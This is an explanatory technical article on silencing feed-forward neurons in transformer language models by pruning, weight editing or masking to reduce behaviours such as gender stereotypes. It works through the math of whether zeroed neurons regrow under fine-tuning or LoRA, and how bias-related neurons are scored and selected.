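# Pruning, Editing and Masking Neurons to Suppress Unwanted Behaviour in Neural Networks

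## What it means to prune, edit or mask a neuron

A neural network computes its output using a large set of stored numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training on human writing gives the model grammar and facts, but also habits its developers do not want, such as stereotypes about men and women. Developers usually correct these habits with more training, which changes most of the weights. A narrower method is to find the few units in the network, called neurons, that contribute most to a habit and silence them. Developers can write that change into the saved weights (pruning or editing), or leave the weights as they are and have the software turn the neurons down while the model runs (masking).

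### The feed-forward neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

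$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer $i$, and $r^{(i)}$ is the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the total by one more matrix, and the result is a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The feed-forward output is itself a sum, with one term per neuron. In the simplest version, which Liu, Sun and colleagues set out in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, neuron $j$ has a vector of incoming weights $k_j$ and a vector of outgoing weights $v_j$, and the block computes

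$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

from the vector $x$ that enters it. The product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in the direction of $k_j$. A fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns that product into the neuron's activation. Incoming weights therefore decide when a neuron is active, and outgoing weights decide what it adds.

Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models use a gated version, in which each neuron has two incoming vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

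$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $h\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream. Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input, so the result stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. (Gemma substitutes a similar function.) Model files hold these vectors in three matrices called the gate, up and down projections: neuron $j$ owns row $j$ of the gate and up projections and column $j$ of the down projection. Gerstner and Schütze point out that $h$ can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, in which case the neuron subtracts its outgoing vector. The same neuron can make a word more likely after one prompt and less likely after another.

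Some evidence suggests that the activation is a sensible place to intervene. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neuron activations as when they used the coordinates of the block's output. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. They argue that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to put distinct functions in distinct neurons. But verb agreement in template sentences is a simple behaviour, and a stereotype may be spread across more neurons.

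A neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in several unrelated functions, and silencing it disturbs all of them. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated, in an October 2026 essay that thezvi excerpts in *I Can See Everything*, that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied, in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. Deleting a neuron could therefore disrupt functions that nobody has identified.

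### One biased completion, silenced in several ways

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, studied a gender stereotype in Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the model ranks "woman" 15th among the possible next tokens and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. One of the neurons involved is number 3114 in layer 20, whose outgoing vector favours tokens such as "herself", "mother" and "woman" over "himself", "son" and "male". Its activation is 1.09 for the nurse prompt and −0.03 for the guard prompt, so it strongly promotes "woman" after the first and has almost no effect after the second.

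Pruning this neuron means deleting its weights or setting them to zero in the saved model. Setting any one of its three vectors to zero is enough to cancel its contribution on every prompt, including the nurse prompt. Editing means making any lasting change to a neuron's weights, such as halving its outgoing vector, and pruning is the extreme case.

Masking leaves the saved weights unchanged and scales or replaces the neuron's activation while the model runs. A static mask is the same for every input. It may replace the activation with zero (zero ablation) or with the neuron's average activation over a reference dataset (mean ablation). A dynamic mask varies in strength with the input or the conversation. For example, *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a gate computed from a bias score and a score for what persists from earlier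 turns.

The table shows what multiple of its original outgoing vector neuron 3114 adds in each case. Yu and Ananiadou measured the first row. The other rows are calculated from it, using invented settings for the edit and the dynamic mask.

| Intervention | "The nurse is a" | "The guard is a" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | −0.03 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0 |
| Editing: outgoing weights halved | 0.545 | −0.015 |
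| Static mask: zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Static mask: mean ablation over these two prompts | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Dynamic mask: multiply by 0.1 if a detector flags the prompt (here, only the nurse) | 0.109 | −0.03 |

Pruning and zero ablation give identical rows. Mean ablation removes the difference between nurse and guard, which is the stereotype, but leaves a push towards "woman" in both sentences.

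No row shows which word would rank higher, because other units also affect the ranking. Yu and Ananiadou found several that push in the same direction as neuron 3114, including a neuron in layer 11 and a unit inside an attention head in layer 18, so "woman" could still outrank "man" without neuron 3114. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), an earlier paper by the same pair, reports that zeroing 18 neurons cut the measured gender bias over 32 professions by only 35.7%.

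### What "reversible" can mean

Researchers often call masking reversible and pruning irreversible. This contrast conflates three questions: where the change is stored, whether the original values still exist, and who can restore them.

*Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) is an early example of storing a change separately from the weights. The researchers started with BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned (trained further on new data) for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such models rely on shortcuts and tend to answer "it follows" when the two sentences share many words. The researchers froze the weights and trained a score for each one, using a loss function that discourages the shortcut. They then switched off every weight whose score fell below a threshold. The resulting mask is a fraction of the model's size, and a user can apply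 it to the frozen weights, swap it for another or remove it.

On HANS, a test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, the best mask raised accuracy from 62.0% to 68.7%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. A mask aimed at a different shortcut, which ties words like "not" to the answer "contradiction", improved accuracy on that problem by about half a point, while the other masks reduced it. These masks act on single weights rather than whole neurons, but they have the same appeal as neuron masks because they leave the original model intact and several corrections can share it.

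Pruning and masking overlap in standard software. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, pruning starts as a mask, as Paganini shows in *Pruning Tutorial*. The library stores the original weights as `weight_orig` and a pattern of ones and zeros as `weight_mask`, then combines the two before each pass through the network. Saving the model saves both, so anyone who receives the file can recover every original weight, even though the model behaves as a pruned one. A separate command, `remove`, discards the stored originals and leaves the zeros. Despite the command's name, pruning is "NOT undone or reversed" by it, according to PyTorch's reference page, *torch.nn.utils.prune.remove*.

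Even after that command, the original values may exist elsewhere. Anyone who has the earlier checkpoint, the file of weights from before the change, can reverse the pruning by loading it. If the original weights were released publicly, everyone who downloaded them can do this. If the developer publishes only the pruned file and keeps the original private, only the developer can.

Whoever runs the software controls the mask. A company that serves a masked model over the internet can remove the mask whenever it likes, but its users cannot. If the company publishes the weights and puts the mask in accompanying code, anyone can run the weights without that code, and the suppressed behaviour returns immediately. Pruning changes the saved weights themselves, so someone who downloads only the pruned model cannot simply undo it. They can still retrain the model to try to recover the behaviour, which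 doesn't require the original values of the pruned weights.

### One vocabulary, several operations

Authors use these terms loosely, so a reader has to check what each team did to the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), an audit of methods for choosing neurons, uses the term "neuron-row masking" for setting one row of a weight matrix and the matching bias term to zero. This is pruning, because the result is an ordinary checkpoint. The paper also defines "neuron" differently, as a row of any matrix in the layer, including those in attention. Zeroing a row of the gate or up projection silences one feed-forward neuron, while zeroing a row of the down projection removes one coordinate of what the whole block adds to the residual stream, rather than any particular neuron.

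Nadeem and colleagues write that static pruning and fixed masking both "permanently remove" neurons, although a fixed mask removes nothing from the saved model. Their objection seems to be that the suppression stays on regardless of the topic of conversation, not that it can't be undone. They also describe their own adjustable gate as "pruning-based". Yu and Ananiadou use "editing" in their title, but in the text they "mask" neurons by setting parameters to zero. Meissner and colleagues define pruning so broadly that it includes masking.

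Liu and colleagues use a mask to limit which neurons are edited, not to silence neurons. Their method, Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing (NMKE), presented at NeurIPS in 2025, is meant to correct facts in a model thousands of times without degrading its other abilities. One such correction changes the year of the next Olympic Games from 2024 to 2028. For each batch of corrections, they score neurons by how much amplifying each one raises the probability of the target token. They select neurons that score above zero on many of the prompts, as well as neurons that score very high on at least one. The mask is 1 for selected neurons and 0 for the rest. They multiply the planned weight change by this mask, so only the selected neurons' weights change.

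The result is a permanent edit. Liu and colleagues call the mask "dynamic" because the share of neurons it selects varies from batch to batch, but nothing changes while the finished model answers questions. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a question-answering benchmark, their method scored 0.94 for edit success, compared with 0.32 for AlphaEdit, which updates whole layers. This is good evidence for confining an edit to a few neurons, but it is not evidence about turning neurons off.

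### Capability cost and resurfacing

A fall in measured bias is not enough to judge any of these interventions, because breaking a model also removes any preference for "man" or "woman". Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 50 neurons with the largest activations in Vicuna-7B, a relative of Llama. The gap between male and female versions of test sentences shrank from 1.16 to 0.13, but accuracy on easy science questions fell from 73.2% to 22.8%. A bias result means little without the capability loss, which is the drop in performance on tasks unrelated to the suppressed behaviour.

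The number of neurons silenced is a poor guide to how much a model's performance drops. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on biology and chemistry questions at high school and college level. When they ablated ten neurons that were active across all of these tasks, accuracy on college biology dropped from 37.5% to about 4%. Ablating ten neurons specific to biology questions lowered accuracy by about two points.

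Resurfacing, the return of a suppressed behaviour, takes longer to test, because a benchmark run straight after the intervention cannot detect a return that needs more training or a longer conversation. Lifting a mask trivially restores the behaviour. It may also return during a long conversation, or because other parts of the network compensate for the silenced neurons without any retraining, an effect called self-repair. Fine-tuning can also restore it, even on data unrelated to the old behaviour. Which of a pruned neuron's weights are zero determines whether gradients, the values used to adjust each weight in training, can revive it.

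## What the equations say about output, reversal and retraining

Some differences between pruning and masking follow from the formula for a neuron and need no experiment. The results below are derivations of this kind, apart from a few named experiments that test individual steps. To keep the formulas short, let $g$ and $u$ be the two incoming vectors of a gated neuron (its rows in the gate and up projections) and $w$ its outgoing vector. The neuron adds

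$$w\,\mathrm{silu}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

to the residual stream. Here silu is another name for the Swish function, $\mathrm{silu}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. Its value at zero is 0 and its slope there is ½, and both facts matter for retraining.

### Writing a mask into the weights

A static mask multiplies a neuron's activation $h$ by a fixed number $s$. Since $(s h)\,w = h\,(s w)$, multiplying the neuron's outgoing vector $w$ by $s$ in the saved weights has the same effect on every input. With $s=0$, zero ablation and pruning give identical outputs.

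*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) relies on this identity. It introduces (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and learns one multiplier per feed-forward neuron, plus some multipliers inside attention. Someone who needs the model for only one task can permanently multiply these numbers into the weight matrices, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Similarly, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) absorbs the fixed scale of a normalisation layer into the matrix that follows it.

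Identical outputs mean an identical immediate capability cost. If masking 50 neurons to zero lowers a science score by ten points, pruning the same 50 neurons also lowers it by ten points. When a study reports different costs for pruning and static zero masking, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in the choice of neurons or in retraining one of the models. (Rounding can cause tiny differences, for instance when deleting a column changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers.)

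Mean ablation replaces the activation with a constant $c$, so the neuron adds the same vector $c\,w$ on every input. To make this permanent, a developer sets $w$ to zero and adds $c\,w$ to the block's bias, a fixed vector that the block adds to its output. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compress Qwen2.5 models. It removes the channels whose contribution varies least and stores their average contribution in a bias. Llama's feed-forward matrices have no bias terms, as *LLaMA Pro* (2024) notes, so the developer must add a vector to the saved file and use software that can read it.

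When the silenced neurons sit in several layers, constants based on the original model's averages become inaccurate, because silencing neurons in an early layer changes the inputs of later layers. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the averages again after each round of removal. At a pruning ratio of 50%, their version of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 46.7% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 36.6% for FLAP, an earlier method that measures only once, and 65.0% for the unpruned model. Outdated averages should cause much less error when only a few dozen neurons are silenced, since that changes the model far less than removing half its channels.

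A dynamic mask cannot in general be written into the weights. In the example of neuron 3114, the mask cut the activation to a tenth for the nurse prompt and left it unchanged for the guard prompt, and no single rescaling of $w$ does both. Changing $g$ and $u$ as well could reproduce these two values. The mask's effect on all inputs could not be reproduced this way, because a detector that switches at a threshold makes the neuron's contribution jump, while $\mathrm{silu}(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$ varies smoothly with $x$ for any weights. If the detector also uses a score from earlier turns of the conversation, the required output may not be a function of $x$. Developers could train the network to approximate such a mask, but that would be a new training problem with its own errors.

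A mask with only a few settings is easier to build permanently into the weights, because a developer can save one model per setting. This takes much more storage than keeping the mask separate. The multipliers that (IA)³ learns for one task take up 4.2 MB, while the model takes up 41.5 GB. Keeping the multipliers separate also lets one copy of the model process a batch of requests with different settings.

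### Which zeros training can reverse

A zero in a saved file is only a starting value for later training. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so whether a zeroed vector regrows depends on whether its gradient is zero too. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the block's output. For a single token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathrm{silu}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,\delta$$

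$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (\delta\cdot w)\,\mathrm{silu}(g\cdot x)\,x$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = (\delta\cdot w)\,\mathrm{silu}'(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,x$$

and training adds these up over all tokens in a batch. The gradient of each vector vanishes if either of the other two vectors is zero. It does not vanish merely because the vector itself is zero. For $g$ this depends on the slope of silu at zero, which is ½.

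If a developer zeroes only one of the neuron's three vectors, that vector's gradient is generally non-zero, so training can make it non-zero again. If the developer zeroes any two, all three gradients contain a zero factor, and the neuron's output stays at zero under ordinary gradient descent, however long training lasts.

Zeroing only $w$ also doesn't change which inputs activate the neuron. Neuron 3114 would add nothing to the residual stream, but its activation would still be 1.09 on the nurse prompt and −0.03 on the guard prompt. For the same $\delta$, a training example about a nurse would therefore move $w$ about 36 times as far as one about a guard. Retraining on data that reward the stereotype would rebuild $w$ mainly through the inputs where it used to matter.

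Data that never activate the neuron would leave $w$ at or near zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) describes a related case for ReLU, an older activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on the whole training set receives zero or very small gradients on its incoming weights, which makes recovery difficult. But a zero gradient in one training run does not show that a neuron is permanently inactive. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) points out that an active neuron can also have a zero gradient because the error is already low. Training on different data may then change its weights again.

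Several experiments show that one-sided zeros do regrow. LLaMA Pro inserted eight copied blocks into the 32 blocks of Llama-2-7B, with the down projection and attention output matrix of each copy set to zero so that the new blocks initially added nothing. Every feed-forward neuron in these blocks therefore started with $w=0$ and its incoming vectors intact. Training only the new blocks on code and mathematics raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 13.1% to 28.7%. The attention weights in those blocks were also learning, so the gain cannot be attributed to the neurons alone. The paper rejected another way of silencing the new blocks, zeroing the scale of the normalisation layer. That makes $g\cdot x$ and $u\cdot x$ both zero, and the appendix shows that the gradient then vanishes.

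*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) adds neurons to a network during training and sets each new neuron's incoming weights to zero, which leaves the output unchanged. Its equations show that the outgoing weights then have zero gradient while the incoming weights do not. On one task, in which a small network had to imitate another, the grown network matched one trained at full size from the start. ReLU has a corner at zero, where standard software uses a slope of 0. That slope would have left the new neurons stuck, so Evci and colleagues set it to 1. SiLU needs no such correction, so zeroing only the gate vector of a modern neuron offers less protection against retraining than zeroing the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron.

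Filters in image networks, the counterpart of neurons, behave similarly. *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sets selected filters to zero but leaves them trainable, and they become non-zero again in the next round of training.

This affects methods that zero single rows. Eswar and colleagues rank the rows of all matrices together, so they can zero a neuron's gate row but leave its up row and outgoing vector in place. The edited model works as intended when saved, but later fine-tuning can reactivate that neuron.

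Exact zeros also differ from very small weights, which can make a neuron output almost nothing yet leave it trainable. Take a gated neuron with a single input $x$ and all three weights equal to a small number $t$. Near zero, $\mathrm{silu}(z)$ is close to $z/2$, so the neuron's output is about $\tfrac12 t^3x^2$. Shrinking all three weights tenfold cuts the output about a thousandfold, but cuts each gradient only about a hundredfold. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, makes the neuron easier to retrain because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so small gradients still produce steps of almost normal length. A gradient of exactly zero produces no step, unless developers zero the weights in the middle of a training run and keep Adam's running averages of past gradients, which can move the weights for some steps after the gradient has become zero.

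Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, retrained pruned networks with a mask that kept removed connections at zero. Under such a mask, the outgoing weights of a neuron with no incoming connections receive no gradient, so only regularisation, a penalty on large weights, changes them, shrinking them towards zero.

Deleting the neuron goes further than zeroing its weights, because it leaves no vectors in the file that retraining could regrow. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that a neuron with no outgoing weights can be deleted because nothing else in the network depends on it. But much standard software expects all layers to have the same width, so developers may find zeros more convenient. Anyone with the file can also add new neurons, as the LLaMA Pro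 researchers did.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix $W^*$ and trains a small addition to it. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, write the result as

$$W = W^* + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and the rank $r$ is typically between 4 and 64. By default $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the product is zero and fine-tuning begins from the original model. If both started at zero, nothing would ever change, for the same reason that a neuron with two zeroed vectors stays silent.

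Neuron $j$'s outgoing vector is a column of the down projection, and the adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B a_j$ to it, where $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$. All neurons in the layer share $B$, so once training changes $B$ through the gradients of other neurons, $B a_j$ becomes non-zero. The zeroed outgoing vector then changes even though its own gradient is zero.

In the gate and up projections, neuron $j$ corresponds to row $j$, to which the adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}b_j A$, where $b_j$ is row $j$ of $B$. The row $b_j$ is specific to neuron $j$, starts at zero, and changes only if the neuron's gradient is non-zero.

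If a developer has zeroed $w$ and $u$ and someone then trains adapters on all three matrices, the shared $B$ moves $w$ away from zero. This gives $u$ a non-zero gradient, so $u$ regrows and the neuron recovers. If the developer has zeroed $g$ and $u$ instead, neither receives a gradient, and the neuron's output stays at zero whatever happens to $w$. Swapping the starting values of $A$ and $B$ removes this protection, because the shared $A$ then moves the zeroed rows of the gate and up projections. The table compares these cases, assuming training data on which the neuron's old contribution lowers the loss.

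| Vectors set to zero | Ordinary gradient descent | LoRA, $B$ starts at zero (default) | LoRA, $A$ starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Can recover | Can recover | Can recover |
| $w$ and $u$, or $w$ and $g$ | Stays silent | Can recover | Can recover |
| $g$ and $u$ | Stays silent | Stays silent | Can recover |
| All three | Stays silent | Stays silent | Can recover |

Developers who prune by zeroing should therefore clear both incoming vectors, and may as well clear the outgoing one too. This protects against ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA with default settings, but not against LoRA that starts both $A$ and $B$ at non-zero values. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) recommends starting them this way because training then tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate better, but the adapter's initial noise fills the zeroed vectors before the first training step. Adapters attached only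 to attention matrices do not change the zeros in the feed-forward block.

Researchers who compress models know this problem, since regrown weights undo the compression. *LoRS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing LoRA methods cannot keep a pruned model sparse. The remedy is to multiply the adapter's update by a mask that is zero wherever the pruned weight is zero, and *LoRS* does this with less memory and computation. The mask prevents accidental regrowth, but whoever does the fine-tuning decides whether to use it.

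### Fine-tuning with a mask in place

If a mask multiplies a neuron's activation by zero during fine-tuning, the loss no longer depends on that neuron. Its three weight vectors have zero gradient and keep their values while the rest of the network changes, so removing the mask restores the neuron with its original weights.

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, multiplies every weight at each step by a factor slightly less than one, usually $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay setting. A zeroed weight therefore stays at zero, but a masked weight shrinks slightly. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained pruned models with $\eta=2\times10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.01$. At those settings, 10,000 steps at the full learning rate would shrink each masked vector by 0.2% and a gated neuron's contribution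 by about 0.6%.

Masked vectors shrink more when training is longer or uses a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay. The LLaMA Pro run used a learning rate of $\eta=2\times10^{-4}$ and weight decay of $\lambda=0.1$ for 15,900 steps. If the learning rate fell to zero by the end, a masked vector would keep about 85% of its size. A neuron's contribution depends on three such vectors, so roughly 60% of it would remain. "Nearly intact" is therefore a fair description after ordinary fine-tuning, but it is less accurate after a long run with strong weight decay.

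This result holds only for masks that set the activation to exactly zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with a constant $c$, and the gradient for $w$ is then $c\,\delta$. The incoming vectors stay fixed, but the outgoing vector keeps training as if it were part of a bias, so the neuron may have a different effect once it is unmasked. With a partial mask that multiplies the activation by 0.1, all three vectors keep training. If the old behaviour lowers the training loss, $w$ can grow up to ten times as large and cancel the mask, and lifting the mask would then make the neuron's contribution up to ten times too strong. With a dynamic mask, the neuron still trains on every input that the detector does not flag.

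*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) includes an experiment similar to masking and unmasking. The researchers set filters in an image network to zero for a fixed number of batches, then restored their original values and continued training. In at least one run, removing the restored filters at the end of training lowered accuracy, so the network was relying on them again. Because the network had time to readjust after the filters returned, the experiment does not show what happens immediately after unmasking.

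### A two-neuron example

A network with two ReLU neurons shows how these results interact. Its output is

$$y = w_1\,\mathrm{relu}(a_1x) + w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(a_2x)$$

with $x=1$, $a_1=a_2=1$, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.5$. Neuron 1 contributes 1 and neuron 2 contributes 0.5, so $y=1.5$. A developer silences neuron 1, which reduces the output to 0.5. Someone then fine-tunes all four weights on data for which the correct answer is still 1.5, using a squared-error loss, small steps and no weight decay.

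Suppose the developer zeroed only $w_1$. The error is now −1. With half the squared error as the loss, $w_1$ and $w_2$ both have a gradient of −1, $a_2$ has −0.5 and $a_1$ has 0. Both neurons start to grow. By the time the output is back at 1.5, neuron 1 contributes about 0.39 and neuron 2 about 1.11. (If training changed only the outgoing weights, the split would be 0.5 and 1.)

Zeroing both $a_1$ and $w_1$ leaves neuron 1 without a gradient, so neuron 2 makes up the whole difference and ends with a contribution of 1.5. Masking neuron 1 has the same effect on neuron 2, but $a_1$ and $w_1$ keep their value of 1. Removing the mask then adds neuron 1's contribution of 1 to an output that is already correct, which raises $y$ to 2.5.

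| Change to neuron 1 | Output before training | Neuron 1 after training | Neuron 2 after training | Output after training | Output with the original neuron 1 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ zeroed | 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 2.11 |
| $a_1$ and $w_1$ zeroed | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Masked | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The last column shows that the overshoot can also happen without a mask. Anyone who has the original checkpoint can copy neuron 1 into the retrained model and get the same 2.5, but a mask makes this easy to do by accident. In a real language model the overshoot would probably be less exact, because normalisation layers rescale the residual stream before it enters each block and the extra contribution may change the outputs of other neurons.

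Retraining can restore a behaviour even when the neuron that produced it stays dead. In the second and third rows, neuron 1 contributes nothing after training, yet the old output has returned in full. Hu and colleagues found a similar recovery in general ability. Pruning two of every four weights in Llama-3-8B lowered its average on seven benchmarks from 64.1% to 45.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 56.9% with all the pruned weights held at zero. Lo and colleagues measured recovery after pruning the neurons tied to a particular concept.

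The example assumes that the new data reward the old behaviour. If the correct answer in the new data is instead 0.5, the silenced network already gives it. The error and all gradients are then zero, so retraining changes neither neuron, even if the developer zeroed only $w_1$. The pruned network still outputs 0.5, but removing the mask from the masked network restores the original output of 1.5 without retraining on the old behaviour.

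## How the neurons to suppress are chosen

Pruning and masking only help if the developer silences the right neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so developers run the model on a set of test sentences, compute a score for every neuron and silence those with the highest scores. The simplest scores are based only on when a neuron is active, while attribution scores estimate how much it contributes to a chosen output.

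### Difference in activation between paired prompts

One simple score uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". If $h_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at the last token of prompt $x$, the score over $N$ pairs is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j(x_i) - h_j(x_i')\right]$$

The developer runs the model on both prompts of each pair, subtracts a neuron's activation on one prompt from its activation on the other, and averages the differences across pairs. For neuron 3114 and this pair, $d = 1.09 - (-0.03) = 1.12$. Two runs per pair are enough to score every neuron in the model.

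But the score measures only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that detects hospitals would also be more active after "nurse", even if its outgoing vector had no effect on the choice between "woman" and "man". A neuron that counteracts the stereotype could score just as high. Fairness Pruning, which removes neurons from the saved model, uses an unsigned score, so the score also doesn't indicate which prompt activated the neuron more.

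A partial remedy is to multiply the difference by how strongly the neuron's outgoing vector favours "woman" over "man", calculated using the model's output matrix. This measures the neuron's direct effect on the answer but not its effect through later layers.

### Activation probability entropy

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for neurons tied to seven kinds of bias in four languages. One of their two methods, activation probability entropy, searches for neurons that are active on one kind of biased text and rarely on anything else. Other researchers had devised this method to find neurons specific to one language.

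The method sorts texts into conditions, such as gender-biased, age-biased and neutral. For each neuron $j$ and condition $b$ it computes $p_j^b$, the share of cases in which the activation function's output is above zero. It then drops neurons that are rarely active in any condition, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result:

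$$\hat p_j^{\,b} = \frac{p_j^b}{\sum_{c} p_j^{c}}, \qquad \mathrm{APE}_j = -\sum_{b}\hat p_j^{\,b}\log \hat p_j^{\,b}$$

Entropy is highest when a neuron is equally active in all conditions and falls towards zero as its activity concentrates in one. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Active on gender-biased text | Active on age-biased text | Active on neutral text | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
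| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.51 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0.51 |

A and C have the same low entropy, so the last step is to check where their activity is concentrated. Gamboa and colleagues would keep A as a gender-bias neuron and discard C.

Like the difference score, this score ignores what a neuron adds to the output. It also counts a barely active neuron the same as a strongly active one. The choice of texts is another weakness. The biased sentences came from CrowS-Pairs, a crowdsourced collection of stereotypes, and the neutral ones from Wikipedia. Gamboa and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources differ in style, so a neuron that responds to informal writing could be mistaken for a bias neuron.

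### Integrated gap gradients

Their other method, integrated gap gradients (IG²), measures the effect on the model's answer. It starts from a sentence with a blank, such as "[___] are always too sensitive about things", and two possible answers, the stereotyped "Women" and the less stereotyped "Men". The gap $G$ is the probability of the first answer minus the probability of the second. The method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $h_j$ in $m$ equal steps, measures at each step how fast the gap is changing, and adds up the results:

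$$\mathrm{IG}^2_j = \frac{h_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial G}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=\frac{k}{m}h_j}$$

A high score means the neuron pushes the model towards the stereotyped answer. Gamboa and colleagues combine the scores over all prompts and select the neurons with the highest totals.

Suppose a model can answer only "Women" or "Men", and that the probability of "Women" depends on a single neuron through $P = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. With the neuron at zero, both answers have a probability of one half and the gap is 0. The slope of the gap works out as $\tfrac12(1-G^2)$. If the neuron's normal activation is 2 and the calculation uses four steps, the values are:

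| Activation | Probability of "Women" | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.245 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.393 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.635 | 0.298 |
| 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.210 |

The slopes add up to 1.371, and multiplying by 2/4 gives a score of 0.686. With twenty steps the score would be 0.747, and as the number of steps grows it approaches 0.762, the full change in the gap as the activation goes from 0 to 2. The score therefore estimates how much zeroing only this neuron would shrink the gap. Using only the slope at the normal activation would give 2 × 0.210 = 0.42, which is too low because the gap levels off as the probability of "Women" approaches 1.

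Scores for single neurons can still understate their importance when several neurons have the same effect. If a second neuron has the same effect as the first, so that $P = 1/(1+e^{-(h_1+h_2)})$, and both activations are 2, the gap becomes 0.964. Zeroing either neuron leaves a gap of 0.762, so each one scores about 0.20. Zeroing both reduces the gap to 0. The two scores add up to 0.40, less than half of the 0.964 reduction from zeroing both, and a ranking could place both neurons below a less important one that has no duplicate.

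In all three models that Gamboa and colleagues tested, zeroing the neurons chosen by IG² reduced bias more than zeroing those chosen by entropy. This fits the fact that only IG² takes the model's answer into account.

The selection also depends heavily on the test sentences. For each language, Gamboa and colleagues took the 500 neurons with the highest IG² scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the English and Chinese sets shared 30.6% of their neurons. The Chinese and Filipino sets shared 12%, possibly in part because the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality. Two random sets of 500 would share about 0.1%, so the overlap is not due to chance, but a mask built from English sentences would miss most of the neurons selected using the other languages. Sets for different kinds of bias, such as age and disability, shared between 11% and 81%, depending on the pair and the model.

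### An audit of seven rankings

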